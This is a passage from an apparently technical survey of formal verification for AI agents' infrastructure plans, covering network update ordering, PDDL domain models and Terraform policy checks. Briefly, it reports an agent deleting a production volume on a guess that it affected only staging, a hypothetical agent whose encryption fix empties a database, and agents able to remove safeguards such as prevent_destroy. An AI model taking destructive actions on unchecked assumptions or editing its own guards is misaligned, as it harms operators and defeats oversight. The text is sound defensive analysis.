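The rates could be quite different for servers and databases, which these tasks do not cover. But an operator who relies on a good planning model to work out unstated invariants takes a considerable risk, so someone has to write them down.

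### Rules from the user: VeriPlan

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) lets people who don't know any formal language write the rules. GPT-4 drafts a plan from the user's request and translates the user's requirements into temporal logic. The system turns these rules back into English so that the user can correct them, and the user uses a slider to set how strict each rule should be. The model checker PRISM then tests the plan against the rules, and the system reports any violations to both the user and the language model.

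The running example is a family therapist who must escort three relatives, one at a time, from a waiting room to a counselling room. The second relative can't be left alone with either of the other two, as in the puzzle of the wolf, the goat and the cabbage. Any plan that escorts each relative only once gets everyone to the counselling room, so it passes an end-state check, but at some point it leaves two relatives who can't be alone together without the therapist. A correct plan has to take the second relative over first and later bring them back to the waiting room temporarily.

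Lee and colleagues tested VeriPlan with 12 people and removed different features to see what each contributed. Participants thought that model checking improved the plans and gave them more control over the language model. The perceptions of such a small group are weak evidence of how many bad plans the checker caught. The sliders that let users relax rules suit a family schedule better than a production database, because a rule that a user has relaxed is a preference and no longer an invariant. A version for infrastructure would need some rules that neither the agent nor the user could change.

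### Committing only on observed facts

All these methods assume that the initial state is correct. In a real system, an agent often lacks information such as which servers are receiving traffic or which environments use a disk, and a validator will approve a plan that starts from a wrong guess. *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (Qu, 2026) addresses this by storing observed facts separately from guesses. When a candidate plan depends on an unknown fact, a language model predicts whether the fact is true. If the prediction is confident, the system uses it to discard unpromising plans. Otherwise, the system looks the fact up. Before the system commits to a plan, a verifier checks every precondition using only the observed facts and what follows from them.

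PocketOS's agent reported that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Under Qu's rule, the guess could have influenced which plan the agent considered, but it could not have justified the deletion. The agent would first have had to look up which environments used the volume. The rule requires that lookup only if `volumeDelete` has a precondition about environments, because the verifier doesn't look up facts that no precondition mentions.

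Qu proves a bound on the risk that remains. Let Q be the set of facts that the system looked up, and let ε(p) be the greatest probability that the answer for fact p is wrong. Then

P(the plan is feasible) ≥ 1 − Σ ε(p), summed over all p in Q.

With twenty lookups, each with an error rate of at most 0.1%, the plan is feasible with a probability of at least 98%. Errors in the guesses do not affect this bound. The theorem assumes that the verifier is sound and that the facts known at the start are correct. "Feasible" means that the plan can run and reaches the goal, so the bound covers safety invariants only if they are part of the preconditions or the goal. The bound applies at the moment of commitment and does not cover changes that other people or programs make afterwards.

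Qu tested the method on 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation called ALFWorld. It succeeded on 98.7% of them, compared with 98.3% for the best earlier system, a difference of less than one task. Removing the verifier made a larger difference, raising the failure rate from 2% to 9%. Before the method learned from failed attempts, its success rate was 88%, and an operator usually can't risk failing on a production system to improve the next attempt. However, looking things up is easier in the cloud, because a request to read a server's status normally changes nothing. In the simulation, the agent may have to open a cupboard to see what is inside.

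### Who writes the domain model?

The main objection to these methods is that someone has to describe every action correctly. A large cloud provider offers thousands of API operations, many with side effects that depend on settings elsewhere. If a description omits a harmful side effect, such as the fact that `volumeDelete` also deletes the backups, VAL will approve the plan and a planner will find no counterexample, even though both tools are working correctly.

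Kambhampati and colleagues reply that a language model can draft the domain model and a human expert can correct it. The expert would have to do this only once per domain, since the same description serves every later plan. This saves work, but there is less evidence that the drafts are good. The most discouraging example is the GPT-4o translations mentioned earlier, most of which had the wrong meaning, though the model is old. More recently, Huang and colleagues had models write the problem in PDDL or another formal language for a solver, and the added sentence roughly halved performance there too. They scored the results by validating each plan against a correct PDDL model that people had written, which an operator who needs a language model to draft the domain model does not have.

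*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a benchmark that uses a planner to test whether specifications written by language models are executable. Such a test can catch malformed actions and unreachable goals, but not a missing side effect, because a specification in which `volumeDelete` doesn't delete the backups is still executable.

Omitting a harmful effect from a draft domain model is more dangerous than including a precondition that the real action doesn't have. With the effect missing, the validator approves bad plans, and nobody notices until one of them runs. An extra precondition makes the planner reject good plans, which someone complains about sooner or later. So the human expert should probably spend most of the time on effects. Running each action in a disposable environment and comparing the facts recorded before and after would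 also help. This would have exposed the loss of the backups at Railway if the tester had thought to record whether backups existed.

A language model should not write both a plan and the domain model that describes the plan's actions without an independent check. If the plan relies on a false assumption that a deletion affects only staging, the domain model could contain the same assumption, and the validator would then approve the plan.

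The reply to the objection is most convincing when the agent has few actions. Three definitions cover upgrades to any number of servers, and an expert can review them in an afternoon. No one can write a domain model for an agent with an unrestricted command line, because a single command can run any program. Networks suit this approach because a switch forwards packets according to explicit rules that a program can read and model directly.

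## Ordering network updates so that every intermediate state is safe

Computers send data in small units called packets, and a switch forwards them according to a table of rules. Each rule has a pattern, such as "packets addressed to d", and an action, such as "send through port 3" or "drop". A program that reads the tables of all the switches can work out where any packet will go. For networks, researchers could therefore define the problem of unsafe intermediate states exactly, and they had working solutions years before anyone used a language model to plan such changes.

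Much of this work concerns software-defined networking, in which a central program, the controller, sets the forwarding rules on every switch. The controller can plan a new configuration for the whole network but can change only one switch at a time. During an update, packets keep arriving while some switches follow the new rules and others follow the old ones. Even when the old and new configurations are both correct, a mixture of them can send packets in circles, lose them or let them past a firewall, as McClurg, Hojjat and colleagues explain in *Efficient Synthesis of Network Updates* (2014).

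*Toward Synthesis of Network Updates* (Noyes, Warszawski and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with a firewall. An entry switch sends authenticated users' packets through switches F1 and F2, which let everything pass, and guests' packets through F3, which allows only web traffic. The operator wants F2 to filter guest traffic as well. If the entry switch gets its new rules first, guests' packets go through F2 before it starts filtering them. In a safe sequence, the entry switch first stops sending authenticated users' packets to F2. Once the packets already in transit have left the network, F2 starts filtering. The entry switch then starts sending guests' packets to F2.

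### A network with eight configurations

Take four switches, s, a, b and d. Packets enter at s and leave at d. The old path is s, a, b, d, and the new path is s, b, a, d. Each switch treats all packets for d alike, so the update changes one rule on each of three switches:

- s sends packets to b instead of a.
- a sends packets to d instead of b.
- b sends packets to a instead of d.

A plan for this update runs three actions once each, so there are 3! = 6 possible orders. The state is the set of switches that have their new rule, so there are 2³ = 8 possible states.

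| Switches with the new rule | Path from s | Reaches d | Reaches d through a | Reaches d through a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | s, a, b, d | yes | yes | yes |
| s | s, b, d | yes | **no** | **no** |
| a | s, a, d | yes | yes | **no** |
| b | s, a, b, a, b, … | **no** | **no** | **no** |
| s, a | s, b, d | yes | **no** | **no** |
| s, b | s, b, a, b, a, … | **no** | **no** | **no** |
| a, b | s, a, d | yes | yes | **no** |
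| s, a, b | s, b, a, d | yes | yes | yes |

If the invariant is only that packets reach d without looping, two configurations break it. In both, b has its new rule and a still has its old one, so the two switches send packets back and forth. Of the six possible orders, only the three that update a before b avoid these configurations.

If every packet must cross a firewall on a, s has to update after b. Otherwise, packets would go from s to b and straight on to d, bypassing the firewall. This leaves only the order a, b, s. Larsen, Mariegaard and colleagues use this case in *AllSynth* to introduce their tool for ordering updates.

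No order works if packets must cross both a and b, for example because b scans them for malware. Updating s first makes packets skip a, updating a first makes them skip b, and updating b first creates a loop. Temporary detours don't help either, because only the old and new paths visit both switches on the way to d. These paths differ at all three switches, so the controller cannot get from one to the other by changing a single switch.

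### Version tags

The way out is to let each switch hold both sets of rules for a while, which the servers in the earlier upgrade example could not do with their software versions. Mark Reitblatt and colleagues described this method, the two-phase update, in 2012. It relies on a version number, or tag, that the entry switch writes into each packet. In the four-switch network, it works as follows:

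1. All packets carry tag 1, and the old rules apply only to packets with that tag. The controller adds the new rules to a and b, but for packets with tag 2. No such packets exist yet, so traffic doesn't change.
2. The controller updates s, which now writes tag 2 into arriving packets and sends them to b. Switch b sends them to a, and a sends them to d. Packets with tag 1 that are still under way continue along the old path.
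3. When the last packet with tag 1 has left, the controller deletes the old rules.

An update is called consistent if every packet follows either the old path or the new path from start to finish. If the old and new configurations both satisfy a requirement on the path of a single packet, that requirement holds throughout the update, even if nobody has written it down. This is a considerable advantage over most other methods of checking plans, for which incomplete specifications are a weak point.

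The main drawback of a two-phase update is the memory it needs. Switches often store their rules in specialized memory that is expensive and uses a lot of power, and a two-phase update can double the number of rules during the transition. In a small trial by McClurg and colleagues, several switches temporarily held twice as many rules as they did with a well-ordered update. A switch whose memory is already more than half full may not have room. The method can also be slow, because changing one rule sometimes takes about 10 milliseconds and a two-phase update changes many. Larsen and colleagues add that the switches must modify packet headers to carry the tags.

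Two-phase updates guarantee more than many operators need. An operator who cares only about delivery can update the four-switch network in any of three safe orders, with no extra rules. So McClurg and colleagues propose that the operator state which properties matter and a program search for an update order that preserves them.

### Describing a packet's path in temporal logic

The program needs the properties written in a formal language, and McClurg and colleagues use linear temporal logic (LTL). An LTL formula is true or false for a given sequence, and its operators refer to positions in that sequence.

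| Formula | Meaning at a given position |
|---|---|
| X p | p holds at the next position |
| F p | p holds now or at some later position |
| G p | p holds now and at every later position |
| p U q | q holds now or at some later position, and p holds at every position before that |

Here the sequence is the journey of one packet, and each position is a place the packet passes through. Delivery from s to d becomes

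(port = s) → F (port = d),

which means that a packet at s eventually gets to d. The rule that it must cross a firewall w on the way becomes

(port = s) → ((port ≠ d) U ((port = w) ∧ F (port = d))).

The packet must not reach d until it has visited w, and it must reach d afterwards. If the firewall is on a, the path s, b, d breaks this rule because the packet reaches d without visiting a. Longer formulas can require several stops in a fixed order. LTL describes infinite sequences, so a finished path is treated as repeating its last position forever.

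Each of these formulas describes one packet in one configuration. The safety invariant of the whole update is that the formula holds for every packet in every configuration the network passes through, and the search for an order enforces this.

To check a configuration, the tool builds a Kripke structure, the standard model in model checking. Each state is a place where a packet can be, each transition follows a forwarding rule, and the labels record the port and the relevant header fields. Updating a switch changes only the transitions that leave it. The tool doesn't handle switches that rewrite packet headers, though McClurg and colleagues think support for them would be simple to add.

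### Searching for a safe order

With 13 switches to update, there are about 6.2 billion orders but only 2¹³ = 8,192 configurations. The algorithm, which both papers call OrderUpdate, therefore searches configurations and never checks the same one twice. It searches depth-first, following one order as far as it can and going back a step when it gets stuck.

In the four-switch network with a firewall on a, the search could go like this:

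1. The old configuration passes the check.
2. The search updates s. Packets now take the path s, b, d and miss the firewall. The model checker returns this path as a counterexample, and the algorithm records that no configuration may have the new rule on s and the old rule on b.
3. The search goes back and updates a instead. This configuration passes.
4. It considers updating s next. The recorded counterexample already excludes that configuration, so the algorithm skips it without calling the model checker.
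5. It updates b, which passes, and then s, which completes the update. The result is the order a, b, s.

The search checked five of the eight configurations. It skips more configurations in larger networks, because a counterexample involves only the switches on one packet's path. A counterexample that involves two of the switches to be updated rules out a quarter of all configurations.

Counterexamples can also prove that no safe order exists. Suppose packets must cross both a and b. Updating s first sends packets along s, b, d, which skips a, so b must be updated before s. Updating a first sends them along s, a, d, which skips b, so s must be updated before a. Updating b first creates a loop, so s or a must be updated before b. The first two constraints require b to be updated first, which contradicts the third. The tool passes these constraints to a SAT solver, a program that checks whether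 a set of true-or-false conditions can all hold at once, and stops as soon as they conflict.

The model checker also avoids rechecking the whole network after each update. It labels each state with the parts of the formula that hold for packets starting there. In a network without loops, a state's label depends only on the states that come after it. So when the search updates a switch, the checker recalculates the labels at that switch and then works backwards along the paths that lead to it, stopping wherever a label stays the same.

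### Packets under way

A packet in transit during a configuration change can be misrouted even if every configuration in the sequence is safe. Suppose the update order is a, b, s, and a sends a packet to b under its old rule just before the controller updates both switches in quick succession. By the time the packet arrives, b's new rule sends it back to a, which sends it on to d. The packet is delivered, but it has crossed a twice, which would happen in any of the eight configurations only if there were a permanent loop. In another network, the same effect can make a packet bypass both of two scanners, even though every configuration would have sent it through one of them.

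The remedy is a wait, a pause long enough for packets already in the network to leave. The algorithm first puts a wait between every two updates. At most one switch then changes its rule during a packet's journey, and the packet always follows a path that a single configuration would produce, so the model checker can examine the configurations one at a time. A second pass removes most of the unnecessary waits. It drops the wait before updating a switch if that switch cannot receive any packet that an already updated switch handled under its old rule. In the order a, b, s, the algorithm must keep the wait between a and b, but it can drop the one between b and s because no packet travels from b back to s.

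Waits cost little time in a data centre. Updating a switch can take seconds, while a packet may cross the whole network in microseconds.

McClurg and colleagues prove that the algorithm is sound, so every sequence it returns preserves the property. They also prove a limited form of completeness, meaning that if a safe sequence exists that updates each switch at most once, with waits in between, the algorithm finds one. The proofs assume that no switch or link fails and that each switch replaces its table in a single step. They cover only the algorithm, so the 7,000 lines of code that implement it could still contain mistakes. Noyes and colleagues state a further assumption, that nobody else updates the network at the same time. The AWS outage described in a later section shows what can happen when two programs make changes at once.

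If a search finds that no safe order exists, that result applies only to the kind of step it considered. Noyes and colleagues describe a ring of switches that pass packets clockwise until they reach their destination. An operator cannot safely reverse the direction by replacing each switch's whole table in turn, because the first switch to change sends some packets back to its neighbour, which returns them. The controller can reverse it safely by changing individual rules, one destination at a time. In an example by Larsen and colleagues, the solution is to give one switch a temporary rule and update it again at the end. Their tool looks for such sequences once it has proved that no simple order exists. It also returns all the safe orders, so an operator can choose one that updates certain switches first.

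### Speed of the search

Larsen and colleagues point out that finding a safe order is NP-hard even for simple properties, so no known algorithm is fast on every network. In practice, speed on networks of realistic size matters most. Noyes and colleagues ran the first version of OrderUpdate on a laptop, using the existing model checker NuSMV. In the first experiment, 13 switches needed new rules and a safe order existed. In the second, 8 switches needed new rules and there was no safe order.

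| Switches in the network | Safe order exists | No safe order | No safe order, counterexamples not used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 s | 19 s | 101 s |
| 250 | 83 s | 170 s | 1,793 s |
| 500 | 355 s | 900 s | 6,269 s |
| 1,000 | 1,101 s | 3,963 s | timed out |

Learning from counterexamples cut the time for an impossible update on 500 switches by about 85%. The waits also saved a lot of time. On the largest network in the first experiment, OrderUpdate took 1,101 seconds (more than 18 minutes), while a variant that had to consider packets travelling during an update took 12,077 seconds, about eleven times as long. Noyes and colleagues still considered their prototype far too slow for operators to use on a live network. Impossible updates took the longest, with the search running for more than 45 minutes when 10 of 500 switches had to be updated.

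The later version replaced NuSMV with the incremental model checker. McClurg and colleagues tested it on artificial networks of up to 1,500 switches, with up to 1,015 of them changing. They checked three kinds of property: delivery, one required stop, and several required stops in order. The longest search took 129 seconds for the slowest kind and less than a second for the fastest. They also tested updates that could not be done one whole switch at a time, and the tool reported this within 154 seconds. It then solved the same problems by changing individual rules, taking at most 776 seconds on networks of up to 1,000 switches. In the largest of the ordinary updates, it removed 1,397 of 1,399 waits.

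On 247 real network layouts, the search ran about 447 times faster on average with the new checker than with NuSMV. Most of that gain came from designing the checker for loop-free networks. Checking incrementally, by reusing earlier results, made the search only about four times faster than running the same checker from scratch each time. These averages exclude runs that exceeded 10 minutes or ran out of memory, which were fewer than 8% of the total.

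McClurg and colleagues used real network layouts but generated the updates themselves, by choosing random pairs of switches and moving the traffic between each pair from one path to another. They based these updates on changes that data-centre operators report making, so the experiments are a reasonable test of speed, but they provide little evidence about whether operators can write down the right properties. In the one experiment with actual packets, on a simulated network, updating two switches in the wrong order lost every test packet for a time, while the order that the tool found kept the connection working.

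### Routers that work out their own rules

Most networks have no central controller. Their routers exchange messages about which destinations they can reach, using protocols such as BGP (Border Gateway Protocol), and each router calculates its own forwarding rules. When an operator changes a setting, for example by adding a session over which two routers exchange routes, the forwarding rules change as a result. The routers can take several seconds or minutes to settle on new rules, a process called convergence.

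Operators rely on rules of thumb for such changes, but the *Survey of Consistent Software-Defined Network Updates* (2016) warns that these do not guarantee an update without lost packets. Schneider, Birkner and Vanbever (2021), in *Snowcap*, measured how often updates fail. On 80 real network layouts, they simulated a common BGP change in which routers stop exchanging routes with every other router and get them from one central router instead. When the steps were in random order, half of the networks had loops or lost packets in at least 85% of the orders. The recommended practice of adding all the new sessions before removing any old ones did much better, but it still caused such faults in a quarter of the networks, and in more than a tenth of them it failed over 85% of the time.

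Schneider and colleagues' tool, Snowcap, searches for a safe order by simulating what the routers would do after each step. When an order breaks a requirement, Snowcap identifies the steps responsible and continues the search with a constraint on their order, such as "add session d before removing session c". It finds a safe order within a few seconds, even for large networks.

Its LTL formulas describe the sequence of network states during the update, whereas those of McClurg and colleagues describe a packet's path through the network. An operator can therefore write requirements that change partway through the update, for example that traffic must cross the old firewall at first and the new one later. The operator can also specify that the requirements must hold if any link fails. A separate cost function ranks the safe orders, so the tool can select one that moves traffic between paths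 as rarely as possible.

Snowcap controls the order of the steps, but it neither controls nor models the intermediate states the network passes through as it converges after each step. A single step can set off many messages between routers, and each message may change a forwarding rule. Schneider and colleagues prove that requirements about paths, such as crossing a firewall, hold even during convergence. They cannot prove the same for delivery, because these protocols normally cause temporary loops and packet loss as they converge.

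*Taming the transient while reconfiguring BGP* (2023) describes Chameleon, a system that models which events must happen before which others and uses this order to control how routes spread from router to router. The specified invariants provably hold at every moment of the change. In most experiments, Chameleon needed less than a minute to calculate a plan and a few minutes to carry it out. In a blog post with the same title, Schneider explains that each command has a precondition and runs only once the network has converged far enough to meet it.

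A program carrying out such a plan issues a command, observes the network, and sends the next command only once the network's observed state allows it. A script that sends commands at fixed intervals may be safe on most days but fail when one router is slow. The *Survey of Consistent Software-Defined Network Updates* notes that lost or delayed commands can likewise leave a network in a disrupted state that is hard to diagnose. It describes a system that contacts the routers directly and checks that each operation has finished.

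### Agents that change networks

Configuration changes cause many of the failures in large networks. Schneider and colleagues cite a report from the Chinese technology company Alibaba that 56% of its network incidents resulted from operators updating configurations. An AI agent would face the same ordering problem as those operators, who were people experienced with the network.

Bilal and colleagues describe several tools that could check an agent's changes. Batfish calculates the forwarding rules a proposed configuration would produce, so an operator can examine them before anything changes. VeriFlow sits between the controller and the switches and blocks unsafe rules. Like other runtime monitors, it doesn't look ahead. If it enforced the requirement to cross both a and b, it would block all three possible first steps, and the agent would not learn that it needed version tags.

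Checking each change also becomes harder when many arrive at once. Guo and Chen (2022), in *Flash Fast, Consistent Data Plane Verification for Large Scale Network Settings*, call this an update storm and found that existing verifiers could not keep up. Update storms can happen when an operator sets up a new network or when a large network recovers from a disruption.

Bilal and colleagues warn that when an agent updates a network, the wrong update order can be unsafe even if the final state is correct. They propose that an agent with permission to make changes should work under a contract. The contract includes gates that the agent cannot bypass and a protocol for introducing the change in stages, undoing it and recording what happened. A reviewer would see the proposed differences, the preconditions, the completed checks, the plan for a limited first trial and the conditions for reversing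 the change.

There is little evidence yet of how well this proposal works. Of the 13 operational systems in the survey, five could propose or make changes, and four of these had executed some under restricted conditions. None of the five had been evaluated on the full sequence of proposal, independent verification, execution and rollback. Experiments with OrderUpdate, Snowcap and Chameleon show that software can find safe update orders for large networks, but those experiments did not involve agents.

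The most promising approach is probably for the agent to write the new configuration and for a synthesis tool to find the order of updates. Bilal and colleagues report that language models are unreliable when they write router configurations alone, and that correct results depend on verifiers and repeated repair. The tool is better suited to choosing the order because it can also prove that no safe order exists, and the agent could use its counterexamples to identify which requirement rules one out.

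The agent would still need to give the tool a list of invariants. With an empty list, the tool could return any order, including one that lets traffic bypass the firewall. Version tags reduce this risk because they preserve every path property that the old and new configurations share, whether or not anyone has listed it. They don't protect against errors in the agent's new configuration. If that configuration lets guests past the firewall, a two-phase update will still install it.

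If the agent receives the safe order as text and updates the switches with separate commands, it can leave out a wait or change the order after an error message. It would be safer to give the agent a single tool that runs the whole verified sequence, including the waits, and to withhold the credentials for individual switches.

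## Checking Terraform plans written by language models

In a cloud account managed with Terraform, an agent writes the desired configuration, and Terraform works out the changes and their order. This resembles the division of work suggested above for networks, except that Terraform derives the order from dependencies between resources, without regard to safety invariants. The operator therefore has to check the planned changes before Terraform applies them.

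### From files to a plan

*Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three representations of the same infrastructure: the configuration files, the state file (Terraform's record of the resources it manages) and the live cloud. The cloud provides no central view of its resources, so a program has to query each one separately and can only query those it already knows about.

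The command `terraform plan` first updates the record by querying the cloud about each resource listed there. It then compares the files with the record and produces one action per resource. *Machine-Readable UI*, a documentation page by Terraform's developer HashiCorp, lists the possible actions as no-op, create, read, update, replace, delete and move. An update changes a resource in place. If the cloud provider can't change the edited attribute on an existing resource, Terraform plans a replacement, which deletes the old resource and creates a new one.

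Terraform uses a dependency graph to order its actions. If a server's description refers to a network, for example, Terraform creates the network first. HashiCorp's *Dependency Graph* explains that a resource due for replacement becomes two nodes, one for deletion and one for creation, because the two often need different positions in the order. An action starts as soon as everything it depends on has finished. By default, Terraform works on up to ten nodes at once, according to HashiCorp's *Resource Graph*.

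Some values don't exist when Terraform makes the plan. For example, the cloud assigns a new server's address only when it creates the server. HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview* describes how Terraform exports a plan as data that other programs can read. The export contains the planned action for each resource and the expected values, but leaves out values that are still unknown.

An operator can check the source files before planning, the computed plan before applying it, or the running system afterwards. Anyone who checks the plan should save it to a file and apply that file. When run without that file, `terraform apply` computes a new plan, which may differ from the one that passed the check.

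### An encrypted, private and empty database

Suppose a security scanner warns that a company's booking database is unencrypted, and an agent clears the warning by editing one line:

```
resource "aws_db_instance" "bookings" {
  engine              = "postgres"
  publicly_accessible = false
  storage_encrypted   = true      # was false
  skip_final_snapshot = true
}
```

AWS can encrypt this kind of database only when creating it, so Terraform plans a replacement. The last line, which was already in the file, means that Terraform won't keep a final copy of the old database. Shortened, the entry in the exported plan looks like this:

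```
"address": "aws_db_instance.bookings",
"type": "aws_db_instance",
"change": {
  "actions": ["delete", "create"],
  "before": {"publicly_accessible": false, "storage_encrypted": false},
  "after":  {"publicly_accessible": false, "storage_encrypted": true}
}
```

A typical security rule requires every database to be encrypted and closed to the public internet. The values under `after` satisfy this rule, so a check of the end state passes. But the new database will be empty, because the bookings were in the old one.

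To catch this, a rule has to examine the actions. Many operators write such rules in Rego, the language of a program called Open Policy Agent (OPA), a practice known as policy as code:

```
package terraform
import rego.v1

deny contains msg if {
  some rc in input.resource_changes
  rc.type == "aws_db_instance"
  "delete" in rc.change.actions
  msg := sprintf("%s would be deleted", [rc.address])
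}
```

The rule produces a message for every AWS database whose list of planned actions includes a deletion, and the operator's pipeline does not apply any plan that produces a message. Terraform lists a replacement as a deletion and a creation, in the order it will perform them, so the rule also catches replacements, which a rule that looked for exactly `["delete"]` would miss.

| Check | What it examines | Result |
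|---|---|---|
| Scan of the source file | the wanted attributes | pass |
| End-state rule on the plan | the values under `after` | pass |
| Rule over planned actions | the list `["delete", "create"]` | **fail** |
| Query to the running system | the new database's attributes | pass |

The last check could detect the loss by counting the bookings, but only after they are gone. A safer way to encrypt the database is to copy a snapshot with encryption switched on and restore a new database from the copy.

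The rule over planned actions is a frame condition, since it requires every plan to leave existing databases in place. Operators sometimes want to retire a database, so the rule needs exceptions, which should be stored where the agent can't edit them. Terraform's own `prevent_destroy` setting makes it reject any plan that would destroy the database. However, the setting is part of the resource's configuration, so an agent that can edit the configuration can remove it.

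### What rules over planned actions miss

Some changes destroy data without deleting a resource. For example, an agent can configure a storage bucket to erase every file after one day. Terraform treats this setting as a new resource, so the plan contains only the action `create`. To catch this, someone has to know about the side effect and write a rule for that type of resource, just as the author of a PDDL domain has to list an action's harmful effects.

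A rule that examines each replacement separately can also miss an outage caused by the order of operations. Suppose an edit forces Terraform to replace all three web servers from the earlier upgrade example. None of the replacements depends on another, so Terraform starts all three deletions at once and the site goes down. The three deletions and three creations could run in 6!/(2!)³ = 90 different orders, and only six of these keep two servers running throughout. A rule that allows only one server replacement per plan would prevent the outage, though the operator would have to apply three plans in turn. A rule can also require Terraform to create each new server before deleting the old one, which appears in the plan as `["create", "delete"]`. Even then, the new server may not be ready for traffic when Terraform deletes the old one.

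Terraform can also stop partway through a plan. If AWS deletes the three old servers and then refuses to create new ones because the account has reached a limit, Terraform doesn't restore the old ones. Each server can be old, absent or new when the run stops, so there are 3³ = 27 possible outcomes. The end-state check examines only the one in which all three are new. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) adds that bugs in Terraform modules, provider plugins or cloud APIs can leave resources partly created, such as a virtual machine without its firewall rules, sometimes with no error message.

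Unknown values can let a bad plan through. Suppose a Rego rule rejects any firewall entry that admits traffic from every address on the internet. If the permitted addresses depend on a resource that the same plan will create, the exported plan leaves them out. The rule then has nothing to compare, so it produces no message and the plan passes. The exported plan does mark which attributes are unknown, so a stricter rule can block the plan until someone has reviewed them.

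The plan also depends on how well Terraform's files and record match the live system. A mismatch between the files and the live infrastructure is called configuration drift. Engineers whom Yang and colleagues interviewed at a major cloud provider described bypassing Terraform to fix incidents quickly, tune performance and turn on extra logging while debugging. Suppose an engineer enlarges an overloaded database through AWS's website one night, and an agent changes an unrelated label in the files the next morning. Terraform's new plan changes the label and also shrinks the database to its old size. The plan lists the shrinking as an ordinary update, so the rule against deletions allows it. Terraform reports detected drift separately from planned changes, so a stricter rule could require a person to approve any update that reverses a recent manual change.

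Terraform can't detect drift in resources missing from its record. If someone creates an unencrypted database through AWS's website, a rule that every database in the plan must be encrypted doesn't cover it. Yang and colleagues built a system, NSync, that reads the cloud provider's log of API calls, which records changes made with any tool. A language model infers from the log what the engineer intended and edits the Terraform files to match. In tests on 372 cases of drift, NSync made the right edit within three attempts 97% of the time, compared with 71% for a general-purpose Claude agent. With a single attempt, the figures were 80% and 49%. An operator should still check these edits, because Terraform will apply any mistake to the live system the next time it runs.

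Language models are less reliable when they inspect the running system themselves. Abuzakuk and colleagues tested agents based on the open model gpt-oss-120b on a benchmark of faults in cloud services. A standard agent succeeded in 28% of tasks. Their own system, RIVA, which checks each property with at least two different tools before reaching a conclusion, succeeded in 43.8%. When one tool silently returned empty results, the standard agent succeeded in 27.3% and RIVA in 50%. RIVA's higher score with a broken tool suggests that these averages are noisy, but both systems failed at least half of the tasks. For simple properties, such as whether a database is encrypted, an ordinary program that queries the cloud API is a better choice.

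### How well language models write Terraform

In 2024, an early benchmark called IaC-Eval tested language models on writing Terraform files for AWS from English descriptions, and GPT-4 solved 19.36% of the tasks. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, 2026) updates 186 of these tasks and runs each answer through three checks. The command `terraform validate` checks the syntax and whether the attributes exist, `terraform plan` checks whether Terraform can compute a plan, and Open Policy Agent (OPA) checks whether the result matches the request. The paper records each failure under the first check the answer doesn't pass.

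| Model | Passed all three | Failed `validate` | Failed `plan` | Failed OPA rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 14.0% | 144 | 7 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 41.4% | 76 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.4% | 28 | 14 | 28 |
| GPT-4o with documentation | 70.4% | 27 | 19 | 9 |
| …and up to three retries | 84.4% | 8 | 7 | 14 |
| …and the text of the OPA rules | 93.0% | 1 | 9 | 3 |

GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did better than the much newer GPT-5.4 once it could look things up in the documentation. Retries helped further because the model saw the error messages. They also raised the number of answers that failed the OPA rules from 9 to 14, since more answers reached that last check. Of those 14, 11 passed when the model could read the rules. The original files for those 11 worked but didn't use a label the rules required, such as "example", which the request never mentioned. An operator can avoid this kind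 of failure by showing agents the rules their plans must satisfy.

Jouini ran each test only once, so small differences between the scores mean little. More importantly for safety, the tasks involve creating new infrastructure. Passing them all shows that a model can create a private, encrypted database, but not that it can change one without losing the data.

Repairs to existing files are closer to the database example. *IaC-Guard-V* (Chauhan, 2026) tested three models on fixing 50 faulty Terraform files and 20 faulty files for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. A repair counted as successful if the file was still readable, the scanner Checkov no longer gave the original warning, and no new kind of warning appeared.

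| Model, on the Terraform files | Success with one attempt | Success with up to two retries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50% | 70% |

In the single attempts in the table, the model was told only that the file contained a security fault. When the fault was named, the success rate fell to between 32% and 42%. Chauhan suggests that the models focused on the named resource and missed the same fault elsewhere in the file. The retries were more useful because they included the scanner's results for the failed attempt.

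Most failed Terraform repairs left the original fault in place. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was supposed to encrypt a server's disk but instead removed the server's public address, which looks like a sensible security improvement. New kinds of warning appeared in at most 12% of Terraform repairs, depending on the model and the instructions. New warnings were more common when Llama 4 Maverick repaired Kubernetes files without being told the fault, and only 55% of those repairs were free of them.

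These figures probably understate how often repairs cause harm. The comparison is by type of warning, so a repair that adds a second unencrypted disk to a file that already has one doesn't count as causing a new fault. The scanner also examined only the files, and nobody computed a plan against existing infrastructure. Missing encryption was the easiest fault to repair, with a 97% success rate when retries were allowed, but the edit that emptied the booking database would count as one of those successes.

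*Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (Khan, Wasif and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an agent deliver evidence along with its files. The system, MACOG, divides the work among eight agents, including one that designs the infrastructure, one that writes the Terraform code, one that runs security rules and one that tries the result in a test environment. The final bundle contains the results of each rule, the validation logs, a cost estimate, the tool versions and a summary of the repairs. An auditor can check the bundle before anything runs in production.

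Khan and colleagues report that MACOG raised GPT-5's score on IaC-Eval from 54.90 to 74.02, but in the caption of the results table they describe the MACOG column as "placeholder values". They treat the same numbers as real in the text, so it isn't clear whether the numbers come from an experiment. The numbers shouldn't count as evidence until someone confirms them.

The bundle is a good idea regardless of the numbers, but its value depends on where the files are tested. MACOG tests its files in a simulated cloud or a temporary account. If the booking database doesn't exist there, Terraform plans to create it, and every check passes. In production, where the database already exists, the same file causes Terraform to replace it. To be useful for changes to existing systems, a bundle should include the plan that Terraform computed against the production record.

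### Translating rules from prose into logic

All these checks depend on someone writing the rules. Cloud providers publish many rules in ordinary English. According to *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026), AWS's guidance on good design alone contains thousands. Language models can translate these rules into logic, a task known as autoformalization, but a model that translates the same sentence ten times may produce several formulas with different meanings.

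Acar and Goldweber, who did this work at AWS, argue that a formula can differ from the intended rule as long as it errs in the right direction, which depends on how the formula is used. Let s be the intended rule, c the known facts about the situation, and f the formula.

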